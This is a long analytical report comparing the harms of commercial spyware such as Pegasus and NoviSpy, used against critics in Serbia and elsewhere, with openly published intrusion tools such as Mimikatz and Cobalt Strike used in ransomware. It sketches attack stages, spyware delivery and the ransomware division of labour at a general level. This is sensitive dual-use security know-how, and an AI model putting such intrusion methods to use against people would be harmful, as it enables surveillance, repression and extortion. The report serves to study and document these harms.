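# Targeted repression and mass crime as the harms of closed and open hacking tools

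## What are closed and open hacking tools, and who has them?

Hacking tools, or offensive tools, are programs that break into computers and phones, or that extend an intruder's reach once inside. Their users include police forces, intelligence services, criminals, and specialists whom companies hire to test their own defences. Makers of closed tools keep them secret or sell them only to buyers they choose, usually governments, while open tools are published for anyone to download and run. The best-known victims of closed tools are journalists, dissidents and opposition politicians. Open tools turn up mostly in crime against organisations, above all in ransomware attacks, where criminals lock an organisation's systems and demand payment, often with a threat to publish stolen data.

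### How a break-in works

Many break-ins start from a vulnerability, a flaw in a system. The code that takes advantage of the flaw is an exploit. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025) is the founding declaration of a British and French initiative against the abuse of commercial hacking tools. Its working definitions sort exploits by whether a fix exists. A zero-day exploit works on a flaw that the maker hasn't issued a fix for. Once the maker issues one, the flaw becomes an "n-day", and an attacker has to find machines whose owners haven't updated.

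A working zero-day for a current phone is scarce and expensive, and it loses most of its value once the phone's maker learns of the flaw, so its owner has a strong reason to keep it secret. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC warns about the proliferation of commercial cyber tools and services*, the main customers for zero-days are states and the companies that sell intrusion tools to states. By contrast, exploits for old flaws in office networks cost little or nothing and keep working as long as some organisations are slow to update.

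The exploit also has to reach the device. In many attacks, the victim must tap a link or open an attachment. A zero-click attack instead uses a flaw in how the phone automatically processes an incoming message or call, so the victim doesn't have to do anything and careful habits offer no protection. Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists zero-click exploits among the products sold in the market for intrusion services.

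If the target is a phone, the attacker usually installs spyware next. The Pall Mall definition of commercial spyware covers software that gives its user remote access to a device without consent, to extract, intercept, alter or delete what is on it, including by recording calls and video and tracking location. Encrypted messaging doesn't help much, because encryption protects messages as they travel between phones, while spyware reads them on the phone itself, where they are decrypted for the owner.

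A company's network takes more work, since one infected laptop is seldom worth much. The intruder installs remote-control software that fetches instructions from a server the intruder runs, which security specialists call command and control. From that laptop, the intruder collects passwords and moves from machine to machine until one gives access to the files, the backups or the whole network.

Penetration testers follow the same steps. RUSI's *State Permissive Behaviours and Commercial Offensive-Cyber Proliferation* defines penetration testing as "an authorised simulated cyber attack on an IT system", and only the authorisation in that definition separates it from a real attack. Chatham House's *Principles for state approaches to commercial cyber intrusion capabilities* (2024) uses the same distinction as a policy test, proposing that governments stop arguing over which tools are "legitimate"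 or "dual use" and ask whether the intruder had permission. An intrusion is permissioned if the user, the owner or the operator of the device agreed to it, and unpermissioned if at least one of those permissions is missing. These categories overlap (an employer that secretly monitors a work phone has the owner's permission but not the user's), but the test does focus on how people use a tool, which can't be determined from the code alone.

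### The named tools

Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, is the best-known commercial spyware. It takes over iPhones and Android phones, in some versions with zero-click exploits, and gives the operator access to messages, files, location, microphone and camera. Predator, from a group of companies called Intellexa, does much the same, but its operators have relied more on links that the target has to tap. Paragon, another company with Israeli founders, makes Graphite, which reportedly accesses messaging apps rather than taking control of the whole phone.

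Vendors of this kind mostly sell a service. Under the Pall Mall definition of hacking-as-a-service, the company provides the means to break in and often the supporting infrastructure, while the customer typically picks the targets and receives the information. The customer may never see the exploit, so the vendor can, at least in principle, cut off a customer who abuses the service. That isn't possible with a program that thousands of people have already downloaded.

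Metasploit is one such downloadable program. The American security researcher H. D. Moore started it in 2003, and the security company Rapid7 now maintains it. Its core is a library of ready-made exploits, most of them for flaws that software makers fixed long ago. The user picks an exploit, enters the target's address, chooses what should run on the machine afterwards and launches the attack. A competent student can learn this in an afternoon. That ease is deliberate, since the program is intended for testers and students.

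Mimikatz is a narrower tool, for intruders who are already inside a network. An intruder with administrator rights on one Windows machine can use it to extract the passwords and login tokens of other people who have used that machine, and some of those will also work on other machines. Its author, the French programmer Benjamin Delpy, had told Microsoft that Windows kept users' passwords recoverable in memory. The company played the problem down, and in 2011 Delpy released Mimikatz, which proved that the passwords could be recovered.

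Cobalt Strike fits neither category well. It is remote-control software for professional testers who imitate a real attacker over days or weeks. Its maker, now the American company Fortra, sells licences and vets the buyers, so the tool is nominally closed. But criminals use pirated copies on a large scale, and the tool is in effect open to anyone willing to run a cracked version.

Closed tools can also become open. In March 2026, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns "Cybersecurity Naivety" Must End* (2026), a set of linked iPhone exploits called DarkSword appeared on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. DarkSword used several zero-days that Google's threat researchers had identified, and once it was public, every iPhone and iPad without the latest updates was at risk. A tool exposed this way can't be made secret again, because nobody can recall the copies.

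There are other exceptions to the pattern of governments using closed tools and criminals using open ones. The Russian intelligence hackers who entered US government agencies in 2020 through tampered updates from the software company SolarWinds used Cobalt Strike. Criminal gangs generally keep their ransomware to themselves or rent it to partners, so the program that locks the files is often closed. They use open tools earlier in the attack, to get from the first infected machine to control of the network.

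### Who holds closed tools

Many governments have bought closed hacking tools. In April 2023, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive arm of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said that more than 80 countries had bought commercial spyware over the preceding decade, according to The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*. Three years later, at its conference in Glasgow, the NCSC put the figure at around 100, according to SOFX, which is about half of the world's roughly 195 countries.

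The 2023 figure counts countries that had bought spyware at some point in ten years, so it includes a government that signed a contract in 2014 and let it lapse. It shows how far the market has spread, but not how many governments operate spyware today. Buying spyware also doesn't amount to abusing it. According to The Record's summary, some buyers wanted the tools for legitimate police work, while others used them against journalists, human rights activists, political opponents and foreign officials.

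The 2026 figure is vaguer because accounts differ on what the NCSC counted. SOFX refers to commercial intrusion software. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) says the hundred countries have procured "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", a term that covers hired hackers and software vulnerabilities as well as spyware. *Spyware Surge* (DigiBanglaTech, 2026) says the countries "now possess" spyware, but a record of purchases can't show what they have now. If Panagiotopoulos's broader term is the right one, some of the rise from 80 to 100 may come from counting more kinds of goods.

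A separate tally suggests that the scale is right. In a paper on the spyware and digital forensics industry, Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that at least 74 governments had contracted with commercial firms for spyware between 2011 and 2023. The "at least eighty" in DFRLab's *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024) is often quoted alongside Carnegie's figure, but it isn't a third count, because its footnote leads back to The Record's story about the NCSC.

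These figures leave out the tools that governments build themselves, which make up much of what the largest intelligence services use. They also don't show who the buyers are. Freedom House has identified 48 governments that pursue exiles and refugees abroad to silence them, and its *How Pall Mall Process Can Help Combat Commercial Spyware Abuse* reports that at least 19 of these governments use commercial spyware.

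A hundred governments can have access to a closed tool. Keeping it closed mostly shuts out private citizens, ordinary criminals, the people whose phones it infects, and the security researchers who might otherwise study it. There is no comparable count for open tools, and there can't be one, because nobody registers the downloads.

The NCSC's analysts encountered this difference when they tried to assess the threat. In *From the cyber proliferation threat all the way to Pall Mall*, Annabel W describes a team unsure whether to measure how sophisticated a product is, how well it works, who has it now, or how easily others could get it and use it at scale. They decided to measure all four. A zero-click exploit for a new iPhone scores very high on sophistication, while Mimikatz scores very high on ease of access. The agency treated both kinds of tool as one problem, and Computer Weekly reported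 that its 2023 assessment covered penetration-testing tools as well as spyware.

### Closed and open AI models

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own computers and lets customers, or only selected ones, send requests to the model. People compare AI models with hacking tools because the developers of both must choose whether to publish or withhold them, and because the strongest models can now find and exploit software flaws themselves. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic was refusing to release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public, which it had described as better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting such flaws. SOFX reports that in the same month the company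 was investigating a claim that outsiders had gained access to the model through a contractor.

### Five dimensions of harm

A ransomware attack on a hospital and a spyware infection on an editor's phone can be compared on five dimensions, even though their harms have no common unit of measurement. Together, these dimensions make up a tool's harm profile.

The harms of closed and open hacking tools can be compared by who chooses the victims and on what grounds, and by the number of victims, severity, visibility and redress. The number of victims depends on whether the count covers only infected devices or also includes people such as a journalist's sources and a hospital's patients. Severity means the damage to each victim, not the total. Visibility covers both the victim and the public, since either may know of an attack when the other doesn't. Redress means anything that can stop the harm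 or make it good, such as restored files, compensation, a court ruling or a prosecution, and it depends heavily on where the victim lives. Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* finds strong oversight of government surveillance more often in countries that have signed the Pall Mall code of practice than in those that haven't.

The way the tools work suggests a pattern for each kind. The entries below are a hypothesis to test against the evidence.

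| Dimension | Closed tools (expected) | Open tools (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the victims | A government agency, person by person, for who they are or whom they know | Criminals, by which networks are weak and which owners can pay |
| How many victims | Few for each buyer | Many organisations, plus everyone who depends on them |
| How badly each is hurt | Severely: exposure, fear, sometimes arrest or violence | Mostly lost money, lost time and leaked data; worse when a hospital stops working |
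| How visible the harm is | Hidden, often for good | Plain to the victim, because the attackers have to ask for the money |
| What redress exists | Little, since the wrongdoer may be the victim's own government | Partial: backups, insurance and police help, though the attackers are often abroad |

Two of the entries for closed tools already look doubtful. Even if each buyer targets few people, a hundred buyers can target many. IET's *Proliferation of hackers for hire risks UK cyber security agency says* reports that the NCSC's 2023 assessment put the number of people targeted with surveillance software in the thousands each year. The grounds for choosing targets may also be widening. UNN's *Britain believes 100 countries have cyberattack technologies*, relaying a Politico report, says that by 2026 the agency was describing bankers and wealthy executives as increasingly common targets.

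The table also can't be read simply as a comparison of closed and open tools, because its closed tools are phone spyware used by states and its open ones are network tools used by criminals. A government that wants to watch a dissident, or a gang that wants money, would have the same aim whether its tools were closed or open. Some of the contrast between the two columns must therefore come from the users and their motives.

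## How do governments use spyware against critics?

A government agency that has bought commercial spyware often needs only a critic's phone number to start reading the critic's messages. The most detailed evidence of how this works comes from a US lawsuit that WhatsApp and its owner, Meta, brought against NSO Group, which made NSO's training slides, product descriptions and staff testimony public. Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus*, from July 2026, combines these documents with findings from its Security Lab, which examines phones for traces of spyware. Many of the documents date from 2018 and 2019, so the current system may differ in detail.

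### From a phone number to an infected phone

A Pegasus operator first opens a "case", a folder for one organisation or investigation, and adds the phone numbers of its targets. Analysts see only the cases that a supervisor has assigned to them. This protects secrets in a real terrorism inquiry, but also means few people in the agency could notice a colleague spying on a journalist.

The system then probes each number to find out whether it belongs to a smartphone, what software and messaging apps the phone has, whether it is switched on and which country it is in. It also checks the customer's licence, which caps the number of targets and lists the countries where the customer may attack phones. Most customers can't attack American or Israeli phones. According to Amnesty International, NSO imposes this limit by policy, not because the technology requires it. The company can therefore put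 whole groups of people off limits.

The attack then uses a zero-click exploit by default, if NSO has one that works on that phone. Otherwise, the system helps the operator write a message to tempt the target into tapping a link. The operator approves the attempt and waits for a notice that it succeeded or failed.

Governments need little skill to use Pegasus spyware against critics, because its maker, NSO Group, does the difficult work. NSO's staff write the exploits, register the anonymous accounts that send them, and run the servers that carry the stolen data back to the customer. Any update to a phone's software can break an exploit, so the work is ongoing, and Amnesty International concludes that Pegasus can't operate without it.

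NSO has described its role more modestly than court papers from the WhatsApp case do. Jonathan Rozen, a fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, notes that a company spokesperson said only clients operate the system and NSO's employees have no access to the intelligence it collects. According to the court papers, NSO and its system handle installation. Both accounts could be true, since NSO can deliver an attack without reading what the customer gets from it.

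When a target is too careful to click a malicious link or doesn't own a smartphone, NSO suggests in its training slides a "close-circle infection", which means attacking the phones of people around the target, such as colleagues, friends or relatives. These attacks can hit people who have done nothing to interest the government. Investigators have found Pegasus attacks on relatives of journalists and opposition politicians, including some who were children at the time.

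### What the operator gets, and what it is good for

A Pegasus operator can read what is on the target's phone and schedule a microphone recording for a meeting in the target's calendar. Pegasus also collects passwords and login tokens, which the operator can use to keep reading the target's online accounts after the spyware is gone from the phone.

An agency could use a reporter's messages to identify sources, and an activist's contacts and group chats to find out who organises protests. Police could use a critic's calendar to decide where to make an arrest. The agency could also leak private messages and photographs to a friendly newspaper. Discovering the surveillance may itself frighten the victim, and a later section examines how this affects other people.

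There is much less evidence of what agencies do with infected phones than of the infections themselves, because any material they take stays in their own files. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that investigates spyware, found that Pegasus had infected the phone of Stelios Kouloglou while he sat on the European Parliament committee investigating Pegasus. The attackers could have read confidential documents and followed the committee's deliberations, but it is not known whether they did.

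The clearest documentary evidence linking a phone to a prosecution involves data-extraction equipment rather than spyware. The equipment, made by the Israeli company Cellebrite, copies the contents of a phone that the police already hold. Russian authorities used it on the phone of the activist Andrey Pivovarov, and one of their own documents confirms that they did so to help prosecute him. Citizen Lab also found that Russian authorities kept using the equipment for political repression after Cellebrite cancelled its Russian contracts.

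### Serbia in 2026

In November 2024 a canopy at the railway station in Novi Sad, in northern Serbia, collapsed and killed 16 people. Students blamed corruption and led nearly two years of protests against Aleksandar Vučić, whose party had governed since 2012. The movement then turned to the local elections on 29 March 2026 and the parliamentary election on 25 October.

On 2 September the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights organisation, announced that spyware had targeted at least 14 people since the start of the year, including students, activists, an opposition member of parliament and an opposition councillor. The organisation calls this the largest documented wave of such surveillance in Serbia (*Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware*, 2026).

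Specialists had confirmed an infection in three of the 14 cases. Twelve of the 14 people had come to SHARE in August after Apple warned them of an attack. Citizen Lab found Pegasus on the phone of one of them, a student. The other 11 cases rested on Apple's warning alone. The remaining two people had NoviSpy, a spyware program for Android phones that researchers first identified in Serbia in 2024.

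Some reports on the Serbian case are imprecise. ABC News' *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes all 14 phones as hacked and infected. Even Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) reports that at least 14 people received Apple warnings, while SHARE counts 12.

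Citizen Lab dated the student's infection to December 2025 and January 2026. The attackers used a zero-click exploit against iMessage, Apple's messaging app. Citizen Lab believes the exploit no longer works on phones with iOS 18.4.1 or later. Apple released that version in April 2025, so the student's phone was probably months behind on its updates. If so, the attack didn't require a zero-day, and an update might have stopped it.

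SHARE noted that the attacks coincided with the March local elections, which is plausible because several of the targets were working on campaigns. Ognjen Rašić, one of the students who received an Apple warning, told Smalley (2026) in *Large group of Serbian opposition, activist figures targeted with spyware* that he had spent about a year on a team preparing for elections. But only the one Pegasus infection has a published date, and the warnings didn't arrive until August.

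#### NoviSpy and the television broadcast

NoviSpy is cruder than Pegasus because installing it requires physical access to the phone. In cases Amnesty International and SHARE documented in 2024, police took phones from journalists and activists during interviews, unlocked them with Cellebrite equipment that Norway had donated to Serbia's interior ministry, and installed the spyware. The version they installed sent stolen data to a server whose IP address belonged to the Security Information Agency (BIA), Serbia's intelligence service. Cellebrite later cut ties with Serbia, according to Smalley.

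The 2026 version has new features to avoid detection. SHARE Foundation found it on a phone that police had confiscated from a student they had brought in for questioning. This points to the authorities more directly than the Pegasus infection does, since an attacker can send a zero-click exploit from anywhere.

SHARE found the same spyware on a second phone after TV Informer, a channel friendly to the ruling party, had disclosed private Viber messages from that phone live on air. Of the Serbian cases, this one comes closest to showing the whole sequence from infection to public smear. However, another member of the conversation could have leaked the messages, and no published document records anyone giving them to the channel. The spyware is still the likelier source, because the phone was infected and the channel that aired its messages is pro-government.

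#### The rector and the prosecutor

Six days before the parliamentary election, Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reported with high confidence that attackers had used Pegasus that year to hack the phone of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade. Đokić had backed the students and resisted government pressure to end their blockades of university faculties. In March, police had raided his offices, citing an investigation into a student's death. He called the hacking an attempt at intimidation.

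*Two Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, research group says* (Satter, 2026) describes the case of Rade Bajić, who had worked as an associate prosecutor on a corruption case over a protected site in Belgrade. The case led to charges against the culture minister and three other senior officials. Apple warned Bajić on 13 and 27 August. Neither he nor Citizen Lab could establish whether the attack had worked.

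Bajić suspects his own government. In a BBC interview that appears in Oslobođenje's *Citizen Lab* (2026), he reasons that spyware companies deal only with governments, that such attacks are expensive, and that he is a citizen of only one country. He also says he can't assert that anyone in the government did it.

#### The denial

BIA dismissed the September findings as "trivial sensationalism" and accused the people behind them of working for foreign intelligence services and pressure groups. According to Mašina's *BIA se oglasila povodom prisluškivanja* (2026), the agency added that it works strictly within the law and therefore never comments on such claims. The statements Mašina quotes don't address whether BIA has Pegasus. Mašina also cites a Serbian data protection specialist, who says secret surveillance is legal only in criminal proceedings for specified offences, for a limited time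 and with a court's approval.

The evidence that a Serbian state body was responsible is strong but circumstantial. NSO says it sells only to governments. The people whose phones were attacked mattered mainly in Serbian domestic politics, and NoviSpy was found on phones that Serbian police had held. A foreign government might have had its own reasons to read the rector's messages, but it would be an odd coincidence for it to target the same movement at the same time.

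Janić (2026) reports in *Oglasio se Univerzitet u Beogradu* that on 5 November, after the election, the university said it had learned that the rector's chief of staff had been under secret surveillance for almost a year. This fits the same pattern, but the report doesn't mention spyware, so the surveillance may have been an ordinary wiretap.

By then Vučić had lost. Early projections in Xinhua's *Serbia's Vucic concedes election defeat as student-led movement claims victory* (2026) gave the students' list 52 percent of the vote and his coalition 39.3 percent. Whoever was reading the students' messages didn't prevent their win, though nobody can tell how the vote would have gone without the spying.

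### How cases come to light

In the first known Pegasus case, Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages in August 2016 with a link that promised secrets about torture in the country's prisons. He was suspicious and forwarded the link to Citizen Lab instead of tapping it, and the researchers found that it led to Pegasus. Emirati authorities arrested him the following year. Ten years after the discovery, John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab told Smalley that Mansoor was still in jail.

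Links sent to targets still expose some spyware attacks. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) describes how two investigative journalists at the news organisation BIRN had their phones examined after they grew suspicious of Viber messages from an unknown Serbian number. The messages linked to a web address that Amnesty's Security Lab connected to Pegasus.

Victims of a zero-click attack see nothing suspicious, so most of these cases now begin with a notification from Apple. The company looks for signs of what it calls mercenary spyware and warns people it believes were targeted. Its August 2026 notifications went to people in 110 countries, according to ThePrint. Apple doesn't explain what it saw or name the attacker, since that would help spyware companies avoid detection. A notification doesn't prove that a phone is infected, but Citizen Lab treats it as a high-confidence sign of targeting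 and sensibly advises recipients to assume that their phones are infected.

To find proof of spyware, investigators copy the phone's logs and backups and look for traces known from earlier cases, such as a program that should not be there or a message from an account used to attack other people. A match can show which spyware ran on the phone and roughly when. If they find nothing, the phone may be clean, or the traces may have disappeared.

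Attribution, or identifying the attacker, is even harder. NSO creates separate attack accounts and web addresses for each customer so that exposing one customer doesn't expose another. This precaution has helped investigators, because if the same account turns up on several phones, the same customer probably attacked all of them. In hundreds of cases, Amnesty International has never found two customers sharing an account. This method groups victims by attacker, but investigators still have to infer the attacker's identity from who the victims are and where they live.

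| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A phone number in leaked Pegasus records | Someone entered the number into a Pegasus system | Whether an attack followed, and whether the entry was only a test |
| An Apple notification | Apple is highly confident that someone aimed spyware at the device | Whether the attack worked, which spyware it was and who sent it |
| Forensic traces of infection | Which spyware ran on the phone, and roughly when | Usually, what the operator took and who the operator was |
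| One attack account on several phones | One customer chose all of these targets | The customer's name |

All of these methods miss people. Someone who ignores Apple's warning, replaces the phone or knows no specialist to call will probably never be counted. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and they come mostly from people with links to organisations like SHARE and Citizen Lab.

### Al Jazeera and Angola

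Attackers targeted much of Al Jazeera, the Qatari news network, at once. According to Citizen Lab, they used online advertisements to infect devices there with spyware from Candiru, an Israeli company. Websites auction advertising space automatically while a page loads, and bidders receive information about the device that will display the advertisement. A company that recognises a particular device can buy the space and show the advertisement only there. Citizen Lab reports that Discover-Tech, an Israeli advertising company, helps spyware vendors track and hack devices in this way. Citizen Lab's findings are the first public confirmation that targeted advertisements have delivered zero-click spyware.

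The attackers targeted at least 45 Al Jazeera devices in 2024 and 2025. EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) stresses that this isn't a count of confirmed infections, but Eldin's *Israel Was Inside Al Jazeera’s Computers* (2026) treats all 45 as infected.

Eldin also blames Israel in the title. Both companies are Israeli, but a vendor's nationality is weak evidence of who its customer is. CyberScoop's *Zero-click iPhone exploit, NSO Group spyware used to target Mideast journalists* reports that attackers used Pegasus, also an Israeli product, to hack 36 devices belonging to Al Jazeera journalists in 2020, and that the suspects were the governments of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

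In Angola, Predator infected the phone of Teixeira Cândido, a prominent journalist and lawyer, in 2024. The infection became public in February 2026, and Rozen describes it as the first public confirmation of spyware use in the country. The infection is well established, unlike for most of the Al Jazeera devices, but the finding doesn't show who the customer was. Cândido has filed a criminal complaint. "I don't know what was taken from my phone," he said in an interview, so he can't tell which sources or clients to warn. He also learned of the infection only about two years after it happened, too late to prevent whatever the attackers did with his data in that time.

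### The larger numbers

Individual cases can't show how widely governments use spyware. People often cite two much larger collections to show this, but neither is a count of victims.

In 2021 Amnesty International and Forbidden Stories, a French organisation that continues the work of threatened journalists, obtained a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers. They shared it with news organisations around the world in a collaboration called the Pegasus Project. According to Amnesty, NSO's customers had selected the numbers as potential targets. Amnesty's *Inside Pegasus* argues that entering a number already shows that the customer intended to spy on its owner, even if no attack followed.

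The list of 50,000 numbers doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. In 2021 Amnesty's lab examined 67 phones whose numbers were on it and found traces of Pegasus on 37. Of those, 23 had been infected and 14 showed signs of attempted infection. Tests on the other 30 were inconclusive. These proportions shouldn't be applied to the whole list, because the 67 phones belonged to people whom reporters could identify and who agreed to an examination.

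The papers from the WhatsApp case are strong evidence that the list is genuine, although NSO has long maintained that it has nothing to do with the company's technology. They include screenshots of NSO's demonstration systems showing phone numbers that also appear on the list. On 9 May 2019, for example, an NSO sales representative reported a failed attack on an American number, and the list records a selection of the same number that day. The papers also show that some entries are sales demonstrations and tests, so even the number of people a government wanted to watch is somewhat uncertain.

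The second collection is *Digital Violence*, a database that links Pegasus to some 300 acts of physical violence. Forensic Architecture, a London research group that investigates state violence, built it. According to Ars Electronica (2022), an arts organisation that published an account of the project, the researchers spent two years gathering nearly 2,000 data points from open sources. These cover export licences, alleged purchases and digital infections, as well as the intimidation, assault or murder of people the spyware had reportedly targeted. The researchers describe their findings as correlations.

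We would expect spyware targets to be arrested and assaulted more often than other people even if spyware had never contributed to an assault. Governments spy on people they already regard as enemies, and they arrest and beat them for the same reason. Mansoor was a target of Pegasus and went to prison, but the spyware may not have caused his imprisonment. He never tapped the link in 2016, and the charges against him concerned his posts on social media.

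The way cases enter such a database adds to the problem, because an assault on a dissident attracts journalists and forensic specialists, who may then find spyware that they would never have looked for on an unharmed person's phone. To measure the effect of spyware, researchers would need to compare hacked critics with similar critics in the same country who had not been hacked, and to know that the hacking came before the harm. Without that comparison, the best evidence that spyware caused harm comes from individual cases in which attackers reveal something they could hardly have learned any other way, such as when an interrogator quotes a private message.

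A tool that reports a person's location and meetings is useful to someone planning an abduction. Forensic Architecture found infections spreading through networks of colleagues and relatives, which fits NSO's advice about close circles. Its database is good evidence that digital and physical repression fall on the same people, but it can't show how many of the 300 acts would have happened without the spyware.

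Polish officials have given a more solid figure for a single country, since their count didn't depend on victims discovering the attacks. They say that Pegasus was used against more than 500 people in Poland between 2017 and 2022, including opposition politicians, as Rozen reports. That is far more than the handful of targets per buyer that one might expect from an expensive closed tool. But the total doesn't separate people the authorities may have had good reason to investigate from people they had no good reason to investigate.

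### The vendors' case

NSO says it sells its technology to government agencies to fight serious crime and terrorism. The argument is a serious one, because criminals use encrypted messaging that a conventional wiretap can't read, and spyware is one of the few ways to read a suspect's messages when police can't seize the phone. NSO also says it has disconnected customers who abused Pegasus.

There is some public evidence that governments also use spyware to investigate terrorism and other serious crimes. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 that Mexican authorities had used Pegasus in the hunt for the drug trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, and that European investigators had used it to stop terrorist plots and break up a child-abuse ring. In 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* described a European police team that lost access to a terrorism suspect's phone after WhatsApp warned roughly 1,400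 users of an attack with NSO's spyware. These accounts depend largely on officials and people close to the industry, and outsiders can't check whether an ordinary investigation would have reached the same result. But given what Pegasus can do, it would be surprising if they were all false.

The known cases don't show how common lawful use is. A drug trafficker who gets a warning from Apple is unlikely to take the phone to a human rights organisation, so the cases that Citizen Lab and Amnesty publish will overrepresent journalists and activists. The leaked list doesn't have that bias, but in 2021 reporters identified the owners of only about 1,000 of its 50,000 numbers. Those owners included 189 journalists and 85 human rights activists. The unidentified numbers could include those of many criminals or many more critics.

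The same customer can use spyware lawfully and also abuse it. Spyware bought by Mexico helped in the pursuit of El Chapo, but Pegasus was also used against Mexican journalists. A vendor's successes against crime therefore don't show that its safeguards prevent abuse.

The Serbian cases raise doubts about those safeguards. By March 2025, Amnesty had found Pegasus used against Serbian civil society three times in two years and had published its findings. The student's phone was infected the following winter and the rector's in 2026. Pegasus depends on NSO's servers, so NSO could have cut off a customer at any point. Either it left the customer connected, or it cut one off and another took its place. NSO didn't respond to Smalley's request for comment.

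An independent audit could establish how much government use of spyware is lawful, but it would need records of what each operator did. Hinako Sugiyama, who supervises a human rights law clinic at the University of California, Irvine, told Rozen that the police should log every action they take with spyware. She pointed out that vendors often design their products to leave no traces and advertise this to buyers.

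## How do criminals use open tools, and what damage follows?

A ransomware attack usually involves several groups of criminals that sell services to one another and may never meet. Open tools mainly help the groups that spread through the victim's network.

### The division of labour

Access sellers, also called initial access brokers, find a way into a network and sell it to someone else. Often they sell just a working login, stolen by malicious software that copies saved passwords from infected computers. Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm, says the average price of access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026 because of automation, AI-assisted tools and a glut of stolen passwords. Its figures appear in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), the annual report of Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency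 payments. Access that comes with control of a large company's whole network still costs far more.

The buyer is typically an affiliate, the criminal who explores the network, copies its files and locks the machines. Affiliates rarely write the locking software. Under an arrangement called ransomware-as-a-service, a supplier writes the program and affiliates pay to attack with it, according to an early manuscript of *Hacked to Pieces?* by the health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay. The supplier usually takes a share of each ransom and often runs the website where the gang threatens to publish stolen files.

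The names in the news, such as Akira or LockBit, therefore mostly refer to suppliers, and different intruders may have carried out two attacks under the same name. The US Treasury's financial-crime office, FinCEN, counted 267 varieties of ransomware in reports from financial firms about incidents between 2022 and 2024. The ten highest-earning varieties accounted for about $1.5 billion of the $2.1 billion in reported payments, according to FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025).

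Like a Pegasus customer, an affiliate pays someone else to do the difficult programming. But only governments can buy Pegasus, while anyone with a few hundred dollars and the right contacts can buy access to a company's network.

Once attackers have locked a victim's machines, the two sides negotiate. Karen Sprenger, who negotiates ransoms for victims, told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2023) about a 2020 case. A clinic in the American Midwest had cancelled 50 chemotherapy and dialysis treatments, and its backups were unusable. The attacker asked for $1.5 million. After a weekend of emails the clinic paid $435,000 in bitcoin, and unlocking the files took most of two days. Tradeoffs couldn't confirm the story independently, though two other negotiators said its details were typical.

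The attackers then have to launder the money. Bitcoin accounted for 97 percent of the ransom transactions in FinCEN's data, and anyone can follow a bitcoin transfer from one address to the next. Attackers generally collect ransoms in private wallets that no exchange controls, then move the money through exchanges to hide where it came from. Some pay specialists to do this. Chainalysis says the groups behind the leading varieties of ransomware launder money differently enough to help investigators tell them apart.

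Access is a small expense for ransomware gangs. Chainalysis traced at least $14 million to access sellers in 2025, compared with about $820 million in ransoms. Some of the $14 million came from other access sellers or from criminals with no interest in ransomware, and many attackers break in without buying access. Still, in the 30 days after unusually large payments to access sellers, Chainalysis saw more ransom payments than normal and more American victims listed on the gangs' websites. This pattern is consistent with the purchases leading to those attacks, but doesn't prove that they did.

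### Where the published tools come in

Criminals usually hide their toolkits, but an operator of the Beast ransomware left a server open to the internet. Researchers at the security firm Team Cymru examined its files, which cover almost the whole attack, and SC Media's *Beast Ransomware’s toolkit revealed by exposed directory* lists what they found.

| Stage of the attack | What the operator had | Kind of tool |
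|---|---|---|
| Mapping the network | Network scanners | Ordinary administration software |
| Finding valuable files | A file search program | Ordinary office software |
| Collecting passwords | Mimikatz, LaZagne and similar programs | Mostly open offensive tools |
| Moving between machines and keeping access | Remote administration and remote support programs | Ordinary administration software |
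| Copying files out | File transfer and cloud storage programs | Ordinary office software |
| Preventing recovery | A script that disables backups | A short script |
| Locking the files | Beast's own programs for Windows and Linux | Closed, for the gang and its affiliates |

Open offensive tools are concentrated in a single row of this table, the one on password theft. That row is important because intruders rely on stolen passwords to spread. It includes Mimikatz and LaZagne, a program that recovers passwords saved in browsers and email software. Most of the other programs are ordinary products that a company's own technicians might use every day.

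One server shows what one operator had collected, which may differ from what he used in any particular attack. The *Ransomware Tool Matrix*, a public catalogue, covers many more gangs. It lists the tools that investigators have seen them use, drawing on US government advisories and published accounts of break-ins. BushidoToken, who compiled it, argues that gangs make a mistake by reusing the same programs, since defenders can watch for those programs and stop an attack before the files are locked. Team Cymru noted that many of the Beast operator's tools were already in the catalogue.

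The matrix is good evidence that gangs widely use published tools. It can't show how common each tool is, because it records whether someone has seen a gang with a tool, not the share of attacks in which the tool mattered.

Newer case data suggest that ordinary software matters at least as much. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, describes the cases it handled between April and June 2026 in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Intruders moved from machine to machine in 76 percent of these cases, often through the same channels administrators use. In 69 percent, they controlled machines remotely, mostly with legitimate or dual-use programs.

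Some extortionists barely need hacking tools. The group Silent Ransom phones employees of law firms, pretends to be from the IT department and talks them into giving it access. More recently, its members have walked into law offices and persuaded staff to let them use the computers. At the other extreme, the gang Cl0p used a zero-day exploit against Oracle's business software in 2025 to extort hundreds of organisations, according to Chainalysis. An exploit that a criminal gang keeps to itself is still a closed tool.

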